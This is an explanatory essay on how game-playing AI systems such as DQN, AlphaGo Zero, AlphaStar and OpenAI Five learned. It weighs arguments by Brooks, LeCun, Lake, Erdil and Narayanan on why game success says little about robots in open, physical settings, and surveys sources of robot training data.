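# From game-playing AI to robots in the open world: sample efficiency, generalisation under intervention, value-conditioned planning and AGI forecasts

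## How AI mastered games, and what a game supplies that the world does not

Researchers have used games to test artificial intelligence since the 1950s. A game has exact rules and a clear winner, and programs can be measured against its best human players. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces one line of work from Alan Turing to Deep Blue. In a 1952 paper, Turing proposed playing chess by searching through possible moves and scoring the resulting positions. Deep Blue used the same two parts to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Later programs learned for themselves how to score a position, and by 2019 they had beaten leading professionals at Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2.

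Robots have not kept up with game-playing programs. Most ten-year-olds can clear a table after dinner, but robots still often fail at it in an unfamiliar home. One explanation is that games lack some of the difficulties of the physical world. A program can practise a game almost without limit, the rules don't change, and what counts as winning is known in advance. Judging this explanation requires knowing how the game programs learned and how much their success depended on these conditions.

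### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning means training a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For example, a small cart might be in a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4, with a charger on square 4. The cart's *state* is the square it is on. It has two *actions*, left and right. It gets a *reward* of 1 for reaching the charger, which ends the trial, and 0 for every other move. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action for each state. The best policy here is "always go right", but the cart starts with no information about where the charger is.

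Designers usually count later rewards for less, so that a short route beats a long one. They pick a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and multiply each reward by $\gamma$ once for every move that the cart has to wait for it. The total is the *discounted return*:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^n r_n$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the next move, $r_1$ the reward for the one after it, and $r_n$ the reward for the last move of the trial. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a cart that heads straight for the charger collects a return of 1 from square 3, 0.9 from square 2 and 0.81 from square 1. These three numbers make up the *value function* of the policy "always go right", which gives the expected return from each state. Actions have values too. From square 2, going left and then turning round is worth 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, while going right is worth 0.9. A table of these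 action values is all the cart needs to choose its moves, since it can take the action with the higher value in each square.

The best achievable action values, written $Q^*$, obey an identity called the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action available in the next state, $s'$. Q-learning, a standard method, uses this equation to learn what each action is worth. Every estimate starts at zero. The cart usually takes the action it currently estimates to be best and sometimes moves at random. After each move, the program shifts the estimate for that move towards the right-hand side of the equation. On the first trial, the cart wanders until it reaches the charger, and only the estimate for the final step, from square 3 to the charger, changes.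 On the second trial, the step from 2 to 3 gains some value because square 3 now has some. Square 1 gains value only on the third trial.

A program can learn the values of four squares in a handful of trials. A video game has far more situations than a program could list, and the points may arrive thousands of moves after the action that earned them. The program therefore uses a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, to estimate the values of situations it has not encountered, and learning takes millions of trials.

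A program learning a competitive game needs opponents. In *self-play*, it plays both sides, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is and nobody has to supply any games. A known weakness is that if strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the program can cycle through them without getting better. A common remedy is to keep old versions of the program as opponents. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) ran 80% of their training games against the newest version of their system and 20% against older ones.

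*Imitation learning* does not use reward. Developers collect records of what skilled people did in each situation and train a policy to predict the person's action. The policy quickly learns to play decently. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues found in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that imitation alone put their program above 84% of human players. But demonstrations cost money, and the demonstrators' skill can limit how good the policy becomes. For robots, many demonstrations come from *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the movements.

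A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, starts as a network already trained on large collections of images and text, so that it links the word "mug" with the look of mugs. Developers then use imitation learning to train it on robot demonstrations until it takes in camera images and an instruction ("put the mug in the sink") and outputs movements for an arm and gripper. They hope the earlier training carries over to objects and phrasings that no demonstration covered. They call such a success *zero-shot*, meaning without training data from the place, the object or the task. It matters which of these is new, because a new mug in a familiar kitchen is a much easier test than a new kitchen.

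### From Atari to Dota 2

The results began with games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) combined Q-learning with a neural network that received only the screen pixels and the score. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, beat earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. Two years later, the same group at DeepMind, Google's AI company, extended the work to 49 games. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* reported that DQN reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. The group used one design but trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so nothing learned in Pong carried over to Breakout. DQN still did poorly on games that require long plans, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

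Go followed in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Plaat recalls that experts had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away. AlphaGo combined two networks, one to propose moves and another to estimate who would win, with a search that looked ahead along promising continuations. It first learned by imitating human experts.

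Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and never used a human game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the loop. For each position $s$ a single network outputs move probabilities $p$ and a value $v$, its estimate of who will win. A search of 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by those outputs, produces a better set of move probabilities, $\pi$. The program plays the game out with moves from the search and notes the winner, $z$ (+1 or −1). Then training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

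$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, and the second pulls the raw move probabilities towards what the search found. The third keeps the parameters small, to discourage memorising. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search then improves the network further. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. It predicted human moves more accurately, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day.

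StarCraft II is a war game in which players run an economy and an army in real time and see only part of the map. A first version of DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 in December 2018. The later version that Vinyals and colleagues describe was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. It learned first by imitating human play, then by training in a league of agents, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents. Even after the imitation stage, the team penalised the agents for straying far from human play, and it found the human data critical to good performance.

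In Dota 2, two teams of five play against each other for about 45 minutes. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI's system OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. Under the match's restrictions, the system handled only 17 of the game's 117 heroes (the characters that players control), and hand-written scripts bought its equipment. OpenAI (2019) reported that the fundamental improvement needed was scale, although its engineers had expected such a long game to require new algorithms.

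The figures below show how much play went into training these systems. The figures for the original AlphaGo are second-hand, with the number of human moves taken from World Economic Forum (2017) and the number of games from Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. The figure for the early AlphaStar comes from DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019).

| System | Play during training | Human examples | Source |
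| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN, 49 games | 50 million frames per game, around 38 days of play | none | Mnih and colleagues |
| AlphaGo | 30 million games over several months | 30 million expert moves | Smithsonian Magazine; World Economic Forum |
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | 4.9 million games in 3 days | none | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaGo Zero, long run | 29 million games in 40 days | none | Silver and colleagues |
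| AlphaStar, first version | up to 200 years per agent in 14 days | replays | DeepMind |
| AlphaStar, final version | 16,000 matches at once per agent for 44 days | 971,000 replays | Vinyals and colleagues |
| OpenAI Five | about 45,000 years over 10 months | none | OpenAI |

A person playing ten games of Go a day would need over 1,300 years to play as many games as AlphaGo Zero did in its short training run. Each agent in the final AlphaStar played 16,000 matches at once for 44 days, which comes to about 1,900 years of play if the matches ran at normal speed.

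### The same list at a kitchen table

Now put a one-armed robot in front of a table where a family has just eaten, and tell it to clear up.

A robot lacks the exact rules that a game supplies. AlphaGo Zero had perfect knowledge of the rules of Go, and its search used them to work out the position after any sequence of moves. At 1,600 simulations a move and roughly 150 moves a game, the shorter of its training runs involved more than a trillion simulated continuations, all of which gave the correct board position. (MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned its own predictor instead.) Whether a fork slides off a tilted plate depends on grease, weight and angle, and nobody has exact rules for that. To look ahead, the robot needs a *world model*, a learned or hand-built predictor of what will happen if it takes a given action, and the model will sometimes be wrong.

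A game can also supply its current state directly. OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values from the game at each step instead of reading the screen, partly because Berner and colleagues wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and partly because drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation needed many times over. The robot has to work out the state of the table from a camera, which can't see the half of the cutlery that is under a napkin.

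Researchers can also restart a game effortlessly, from exactly the same position if they like, though such exact repetition can be a drawback. Mnih and colleagues mention earlier Atari programs that used the emulator's reset function to train repeatedly on identical sequences, and ended up exploiting design flaws in several games. When a robot breaks a glass, someone has to sweep up and lay the table again, dirty plates included, and it will not be quite the same as before.

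Games also allow far more attempts than the physical world does. OpenAI Five played an average of 250 years of Dota a day by running many games at once. Each game ran at about half normal speed, because the engineers could then fit more than twice as many in parallel. A robotics company would need about 91,000 robots working around the clock to collect 250 years of experience a day. Even matching the 4.9 million attempts used for Go would take one robot 47 years at five minutes per table. OpenAI acknowledged that such amounts of experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment". It added that the limitation might be less serious than it sounds, since the same training system had taught a robotic hand to turn a block entirely in simulation, and the skill had then worked on the physical hand. How far simulation can replace physical practice depends on the *sim-to-real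 gap*, the drop in performance when a policy from a simulator runs on real hardware.

Scoring in games is not always simple. Go and StarCraft have a plain win or loss, but for Dota, Berner and colleagues designed a reward by hand that also counted things like gathering resources and characters dying. These extra signals were important for successful training. The DQN group reduced every reward to +1, 0 or −1 during training, which removed the difference between large and small prizes. Still, a computer could calculate each of these scores without asking anybody. When the task is clearing a table, somebody has to decide what "cleared" means. A half-full wine glass may belong to a guest who has stepped outside, and a scribbled-on piece of paper may be a child's drawing. Another family would decide differently, and people often find out what they mind only after it has happened.

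Finally, the game programs were tested under the rules they had trained on, and their developers worked to keep it that way. OpenAI moved its system to Dota version 7.21d eight days before the match with OG. When Blizzard, StarCraft's publisher, changed the set of maps a few weeks before AlphaStar's evaluation, Vinyals and colleagues tested it on the four maps that had survived the change rather than retrain it. Human opponents did bring something new, which should count in the programs' favour. OpenAI Five had trained against copies of itself, yet it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public (counting abandoned games as wins). But those opponents could be original only within the rules of Dota, whereas a robot in a new kitchen may face a higher table, worse light and unfamiliar dishes.

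These games are still hard. AlphaStar chose among roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game of Dota involves about 20,000 decisions. The games also have opponents trying to win, which a robot working at a kitchen table does not face. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that success at a game leaves certain abilities almost untested.

### Three abilities that a game barely tests

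*Sample efficiency* is how much experience (trials, hours or demonstrations) a system needs to reach a given level of skill. It matters much more for a robot in a kitchen than for a program playing a game, which can easily get more practice. DQN had around 38 days of play per game and the professional tester had about two hours of practice, a ratio of roughly 450 to 1. That ratio overstates the difference in learning ability, because the tester also had a lifetime of experience to draw on. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) points out that a newcomer to Breakout already knows how a ball bounces off a wall, while DQN had to learn that from pixels. Later methods have needed much less play on Atari, so any such ratio applies only to a particular system, level of skill and starting point.

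The second ability is *generalisation under intervention*, which means continuing to perform well after an intervention that was absent from training. An *intervention* is a change imposed on one part of a system from outside, as opposed to a variation that merely occurs in the data. Suppose that in every demonstration the family had set the glasses to the right of the plates. A policy could learn to reach to the right of a plate without learning to find a glass, and no test on further recordings of that arrangement would expose the fault. If someone then deliberately put the glasses on the left and changed nothing else, the gripper would close on air.

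Games do undergo interventions, because publishers keep changing them. When the game or OpenAI's own code changed, its engineers modified the network to fit the new version and continued training, a procedure they called surgery. They did this more than twenty times in ten months. One hero, Lich, was removed from the pool after an update significantly changed his abilities. Surgery saved a great deal of computing, but because it relies on further training, it doesn't show how well the old policy would have played under the new rules without help.

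*Value-conditioned planning* means choosing actions by predicting their consequences and scoring them against whatever goal or values apply now. AlphaGo Zero certainly plans. But its $v$ estimates one thing, who will win. Suppose its owner wanted a close, instructive game for a beginner. The rules would still predict every position correctly, while $v$ would measure the wrong thing, and training a replacement could take a great many more games. Household goals change from one evening to the next: quickly, because guests are waiting, or quietly, because the baby is asleep. A planner of the kind meant here would look for the sequence of actions $a$ that maximises

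$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, U(\hat{s}_1, \dots, \hat{s}_H) \mid s, a \,\right]$$

where $\hat{s}_1, \dots, \hat{s}_H$ are the states that its world model predicts over the next $H$ steps, and $U$ is a score that the user can swap at the moment of use, without a fresh round of training.

"Value-conditioned planning" does not appear to be a standard term. Researchers more often say "goal-conditioned" or "value-guided" planning. In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026), for instance, a network learns compact representations of states and predicts how actions change them. Training makes the distance between two representations approximate how hard it is to get from one state to the other. A planner can then look for actions that shrink the distance to a goal state, such as a particular arrangement of objects. Value-conditioned planning also covers trade-offs that no single goal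 state captures, such as how much noise is acceptable for finishing five minutes sooner.

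## The case that game success says little about the physical world

Several prominent researchers think that winning at games reveals little about whether a machine could cope with a kitchen. Rodney Brooks builds robots, Yann LeCun designs neural networks, Brenden Lake studies how people learn, and Ege Erdil forecasts AI progress. Each has argued for part of the case. Put together, it runs like this:

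1. A program can master a game through almost unlimited practice, under rules that stay the same, for a score that its designers supply.
2. So a program can master a game without being able to learn from a few trials, cope with changes that someone imposes on its surroundings, or work out what people want.
3. Ordinary physical work demands all of these abilities.
4. Therefore mastery of a game is weak evidence that a system is competent at physical work, or competent in general.

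The conclusion rests on how evidence works. Write $W$ for "the system wins at the game" and $A$ for "the system has the abilities that physical work demands". A win supports $A$ only as far as this ratio exceeds 1:

$$\frac{P(W \mid A)}{P(W \mid \text{not } A)}$$

AlphaGo Zero's wins at Go are weak evidence that it had the abilities a robot needs in the physical world. Under the conditions in which it trained, it was about as likely to win without those abilities as with them, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

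This conclusion is modest, and it would still hold if the same training methods produced a table-clearing robot next year. Calling the difficulties lasting bottlenecks also assumes that more data and computing power will not remove them. Brooks and LeCun both assert something like this about currently popular methods. Lake and his co-authors leaned that way but were unsure. Erdil claims only that physical jobs will take longer to automate than many desk jobs.

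### Frostbite

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) come closest to making the whole argument, because they found all of the difficulties in one video game. In Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983, the player builds an igloo by jumping between drifting ice floes before time runs out. After its usual 38 days (924 hours) of play, DeepMind's DQN scored less than 10% of the professional tester's score. Improved versions later reached 83% and 96%, but they learned slowly. The 83% version was at 46% after 231 hours, and after two hours it was barely better than random play. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then beat the professional's average score within 20 minutes. This wasn't a controlled experiment, but with a gap this wide that probably doesn't matter much.

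Lake and colleagues also predicted, but did not test, that DQN's play would collapse if someone changed the colours of the objects. They listed other goals a player could have, such as getting the lowest possible score, touching every ice floe exactly once, or beating a friend by a small enough margin not to embarrass them. None of these goals changes how the ice behaves, so a player with a model of the game can keep the model's predictions and change only the score, $U$, as in value-conditioned planning. Lake and colleagues conjectured that people do this, and found it hard to imagine how else people could adapt so quickly. DQN has no such model and would need retraining for each new goal.

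AlphaGo looks ahead using the rules of Go, but Lake and colleagues doubted that it could adapt to a doughnut-shaped board, or to a variant in which the first capture wins, without much reprogramming and retraining. A skilled human player can adjust to such variants without starting again. Lake and colleagues also estimated that Lee Sedol had played around 50,000 games in his life, and that the program that beat him had played 100 million or more.

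One reviewer of the paper objected that the comparison was unfair, because the human players had a lifetime of experience and DQN had none. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point, since people never start from scratch and machines that are to learn like people need rich prior knowledge too. The reply is fair, but if prior knowledge makes the difference, a machine might get it from training on a large stock of other data. Lake and colleagues thought this hope deserved exploring but were "not sure it is a realistic one". The pretraining behind vision-language-action models is an attempt to do this, and an argument from 2016 can't settle whether it works.

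### LeCun: predict before acting

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. By 2017 he was arguing that the methods behind most game programs need too many trials to be practical in the real world, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's announcement of his lecture, *Yann LeCun* (2017). He proposes giving machines a world model to plan with (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). A robot with a good world model could try out actions in the model and so need fewer real trials. It could also predict the effects of a change it had never encountered, and score the predicted outcomes against whatever goal applied at the time.

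Learning such a model is hard. LeCun's example, in Gamble's interview *AI for the Real World*, is a pen balanced on a hand. We can predict that it will fall, but not in which direction. A network that has to predict every pixel of the next video frame can't predict the direction either, so it produces a blurry average of the possibilities. LeCun says he spent about ten years trying this approach without success. His current design, JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), predicts in a compact representation that leaves out unpredictable detail.

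He also has an argument about data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each eye sends the brain roughly one byte a second along each of a million nerve fibres:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

That is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model, so LeCun concludes that text alone will never lead to human-level AI. Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, since most of what a child sees is nearly identical to what the child saw a moment before. By this count, the child also hasn't learned from little data, because it has had as much as the language model, though of a different kind. LeCun therefore objects mostly to what today's systems learn from and what they try to predict, and his argument gives no reason to think that large amounts of video would not help.

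LeCun makes an exception for mathematics and coding, where he says language models work well because manipulating symbols is itself the reasoning. In other domains, he told Gamble, they are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. This claim is stronger than his argument needs, and he has a stake in it. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models, and Gamble is an investor. His evidence, in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (July 2026), is that there are no domestic robots and no machine can do what a house cat does. This shows that the problem is unsolved, but not that world models will solve it or that rival methods won't.

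With three co-authors, LeCun has also attacked the idea of "general competence" in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They point out that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, plays poorly compared with a program that is not particularly difficult to write. They argue that people specialise in tasks that mattered for survival, which never included chess, so beating people at it is less impressive than it looks. They would measure intelligence by how fast a system acquires new skills. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero's victory over its predecessor matters less than the millions of games it needed to learn to win. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has replied that human brains are extremely general because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder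 and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory. On either view, people easily learn to clear a table.

### Brooks: the missing sense of touch

Brooks has spent decades building robots, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he criticised a plan he attributes to Figure and Tesla. The companies film people using their hands, train a network on the video, and hope to get a humanoid robot that can do manual work.

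Brooks argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all depend on prepared data, although enthusiasts for this plan cite them as apparent successes of training networks on raw data. Speech systems receive sound that software has already cut into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split into frequency bands. Image networks receive pixels in a grid and apply the same filters everywhere in it, a design inspired by studies of cat and monkey brains. Language models receive text in word fragments. Much of this preparation comes from technologies for sending speech, pictures and writing to people elsewhere, so engineers already knew that it kept what a person needs. No comparable technology can record what a hand feels and play it back to someone else.

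People rely heavily on touch when they use their hands. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long.

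Brooks also thinks that developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. They train policies that react to current sensor readings, whereas people handling objects seem to follow a plan of subtasks and adjust it by touch. He concludes that the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

The match videos are weaker evidence than they seem. One reader of the essay objected that the woman had learned to light matches with feeling in her fingers, while a system that never had touch might learn to rely on something else. Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag and pick out the right object by feel.

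Language models present a harder problem for Brooks. Researchers had long expected that a machine would need some experience of the world to handle language, and he admits that he too was surprised by the success of systems trained on text alone. Having the wrong kind of data mattered much less than the experts thought. He may still be right about hands, partly because no internet-sized stock of recorded hand movements exists. His case is strong against training on ordinary video alone, and he praises an MIT device that records a robot hand's touch sensors while a person guides it. His ten-year estimate goes well beyond that case, because it rests on his judgement of how long laboratory results take to become products. His own company also sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investors' money.

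Touch is a separate problem from learning quickly, coping with change and planning for new goals, because it concerns what the machine can observe. OpenAI Five received a list of values from the game describing its state, but nobody can give a robot such a list for a wet glass.

### Moravec's paradox

A popular explanation for why machines play chess well but struggle to handle matches is Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to give a computer an adult's performance at draughts or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and the brain has accumulated the results. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it seems difficult only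 because people are still bad at it.

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) similarly argued that sensing and moving are the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is "rather simple" once they are in place. He inferred this from how much longer sensing and moving took to evolve. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and fish about 550 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old.

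The age of a skill cannot be the whole explanation. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) notes that basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. His own explanation starts from the amount of information in a brain. If each of its 100 trillion synapses (the connections between nerve cells) stores one byte, the brain holds about 100 terabytes. He puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes, some 250,000 times less. (Two bits for each of its 3 billion base pairs would give 750 megabytes, which hardly affects the argument.) The genome is therefore too small to specify the strength of each connection. At most it can specify the brain's general layout, its learning method and some basic instincts, and the rest must be learned within one lifetime.

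Erdil then estimates how much computation that learning takes. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and he counts each firing as roughly one arithmetical operation. A person lives for about a billion seconds before the age of 30:

$$10^{14}\ \text{to}\ 10^{16}\ \text{operations per second} \times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds} = 10^{23}\ \text{to}\ 10^{25}\ \text{operations}$$

Leading AI systems already used more computation than this in 2024, and far more data than a person takes in. Erdil concludes that where people still do better, their brains must have better learning methods. He expects this for skills that evolved long ago and greatly affected survival and reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Advanced reasoning is too recent, and communication, though old, is of little use to an animal that is good at it if its companions are not.

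This argument undercuts part of Moravec's. If the genome is so small, evolution could not have stored a billion years of practical know-how in it, but could have supplied a very good learner. The human advantage at physical tasks would then be mainly sample efficiency. The brain figures are rough, and the claim that old skills have better algorithms is a guess from evolutionary theory. Erdil himself calls his picture speculative.

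It does lead to predictions, though. People differ little in skills that evolution has heavily optimised, and they mistake this lack of variation for the skills being easy. Erdil therefore expects machines to take over a skill sooner if the gap between an average person and the best is wide after equal training. In December 2024 he predicted that mathematics, the reasoning parts of research, software engineering, novel-writing and much of senior management would be automated before plumbing, car repair and surgery.

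### Narayanan's objection, and what is left

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox is neither true nor useful. Testing it, he writes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, would mean taking a sample of tasks, rating how hard each is for people and for AI, and plotting the results. Nobody has done this. People cite examples from the tasks that AI researchers find interesting, and that selection alone can create the pattern. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Across all 400, difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for machines. But researchers don't write papers about noughts and crosses, which is easy for both, and they make little progress on predicting stock prices, which is hard for both. If those two groups are left out, each of the remaining 200 tasks is either easy for people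 and hard for machines or the reverse.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning may be recent, but it builds on what animal brains learned long before, and there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for a machine to acquire. The early reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked only in narrow settings with fully specified rules. A chess program gets immediate, accurate feedback on millions of games, but nothing can give a program the same feedback on millions of legal arguments.

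His selection argument is convincing against the paradox as a general law. It is less convincing against Erdil, who claims only a weak relationship between human and machine difficulty and who ranked particular jobs in advance. LeCun's concession that language models work well in mathematics and coding fits that ranking, but it fits Narayanan's account equally well, since a computer can check many proofs and run any program. Senior management and novel-writing would be better tests. Erdil expects both to be automated early because they are recent skills that vary widely between people, but neither has an automatic checker.

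Narayanan's warning about false comfort matters more for robots. Computer vision used to be a standard example of a skill that evolution had made hard to copy. Then, around 2012, deep learning made object recognition dramatically better. Most of the ideas behind it dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book, but they needed faster chips. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough. Sight is ancient too, so the age of physical skill is not enough reason to expect it to stay out of reach.

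The difference between closed and open domains still holds, because it doesn't depend on evolution or on what people find hard. In a closed domain, someone can write down everything that may happen and what counts as success, whereas an open domain keeps producing cases that nobody listed. Go is closed and the law is open, though neither involves much physical work. Physical work can also be closed, as in factories, where industrial arms have worked for some sixty years in spaces arranged around them. Brooks describes how packaging for home deliveries became softer while robot grippers also changed, until suction cups could pick up the parcels faster than any other device.

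So the argument about games is strongest when it is about open domains rather than physical ones. Openness isn't an absolute barrier either, since self-driving cars already run on public streets, more than 15 years after Waymo began testing them there. Engineers can also close part of a domain, as they did with parcels, so that a robot needs much less ability to adapt. A family kitchen is harder to close because the dishes, the furniture and what people want done with them differ from one home to the next.

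## The case that data and scale will close the gap

Until about 2018, most language programs did one job each. A translation system, for example, couldn't summarise text or answer questions. Developers then trained large networks to predict text of every kind, and found that a single network could do all of these jobs and many more. Optimists think that robot learning is at an earlier point on the same path. AI Engineer (2025), summarising a conference talk, describes robot models as following the pattern of language models "with a delay". Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of the start-up Physical Intelligence think that robots have lacked intelligence rather than good hardware, and that varied data and larger models will supply that intelligence (Sequoia Capital, *Training General Robots for Any Task*).

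On this view, Frostbite was a test of the wrong kind of system. DQN started from random weights, and nobody should expect such a network to learn a game in two hours. A network pretrained on data from thousands of kitchens starts a new task much closer to where a person does. Its developer pays for the pretraining once and copies the result to every robot, so each new task needs only a little more data. It doesn't matter if the total amount of data is far more than a person needs, as long as somebody can afford it.

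Broad data should also help with interventions. If the demonstrations came from a thousand homes that put the glasses in different places, reaching to the right of the plate would usually fail, and training would favour a policy that finds the glass. Moving the glasses would then be a kind of change already covered in training. As for goals, a network pretrained on text has learned a lot about what people want from a cleared table, and the user can state the rest in words. Some developers already use language models as planners for robots.

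This is a good argument about variation that the data covers. But an open domain also produces cases that nobody recorded, and the argument needs broad training to generalise to those too. Language models give some reason to hope that it will. Narrow training clearly doesn't. Policies that imitate demonstrations of a single task "remain brittle" (*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, 2025), which is why much of the field has turned to pretraining on many tasks. However, *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning* (Fu, 2026) points out that robots do not yet benefit from scale as language models do, partly because robot data is expensive.

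### Where the data could come from

Developers of language models found most of their data on the internet. There is no "YouTube for robot behaviors", as Figure's *Project Go-Big* puts it, and robotics companies disagree about what to use instead.

Physical Intelligence relies heavily on data from robots. A robot's recording contains its own movements and camera images, so nobody has to convert the movements from those of another body. In October 2026 the company let outside developers adapt its models through an online service. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how these developers record demonstrations, train and test a model on them, and then choose the next demonstrations based on where the robot failed. Almond, one of the developers, had a two-armed robot smoothing the edges of machine parts after four days.

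But every hour of such data takes a robot and usually an operator, which limits both the amount and the variety, as *Phantom* (2025) notes. Pooling recordings from many laboratories is of limited help because the robots differ in their joints, sensors and controls. *GR00T N1* (2025), which introduced NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, calls the result "data islands". Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) also describes a commercial chicken-and-egg problem, in which people won't buy a robot until it is useful, and it won't be useful until many robots like it have collected data. Self-driving cars avoided this because people were happy to buy and drive cars with no autonomy.

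Figure, which makes humanoid robots, is relying on video of people to train them. It reasons that recordings of people should transfer to a humanoid because it sees and moves roughly as a person does. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app that pays people to film themselves doing chores and other work. Users had uploaded over 16 million videos and were adding 30 minutes of footage every second, or about 43,000 hours a day before filtering. Every 1,000 hours collected included 373 different tasks and 116 different places. In an earlier project, Figure's robots learned from human video alone to navigate cluttered homes.

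But walking to the fridge is easier to copy than gripping a wet glass. As Brooks complained, video doesn't record how hard a hand presses, and a robot's hand also differs from a person's. Human recordings can still help. *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?* (Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a limited number of human demonstrations to a small robot dataset nearly doubled performance in unseen environments, with only a small loss in familiar ones.

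Hand-held devices are a compromise between the two. The start-up Generalist has people do manual work while wearing "data hands", a pair of pincers that record small movements and images, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. The device is shaped like a robot's gripper, and nobody has to transport or supervise a robot. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of data in November 2025, and the company had half a million hours by the time it released its next model, GEN-1. But according to *Phantom*, such hardware is bulky, which discourages people from using it. People can also move the pincers in ways that a robot arm can't follow, and the recordings are of little help in learning to use a five-fingered hand.

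Simulation makes practice almost as easy to get as it is in a game. Skild AI and NVIDIA are among the companies that have invested in it. Figure uses it to train robots to balance, and its *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller that trained in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. Its engineers used *domain randomisation*, varying the simulator's physics and appearance at random so that a policy works across all the variants. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on about 1,000 computer-generated bodies with different numbers and arrangements of legs, and it then controlled real robots without further training. Both successes involve moving a body around. Handling a towel or a greasy plate requires a much more detailed simulation, and the policy will learn the simulator's errors.

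Dream Labs and the humanoid maker 1X are working on video-based world models that output actions. The network learns from video how scenes change, and developers then train it to produce the movements that would cause a given change. Jim Fan of NVIDIA supports this approach, according to the software company Daft. He complains that vision-language-action models spend most of their parameters on language, with physical action tacked on. Dream Labs reports that after training on only 30 minutes of data from a new robot, its team's earlier model, DreamZero, could attempt tasks it had never been shown. Its successor, Dream-1, needs no data from the new robot if that robot has two arms with simple grippers. The clips released from simulation are hand-picked, so they show that the model can succeed but not how often. A predicted video can also look convincing but be physically wrong.

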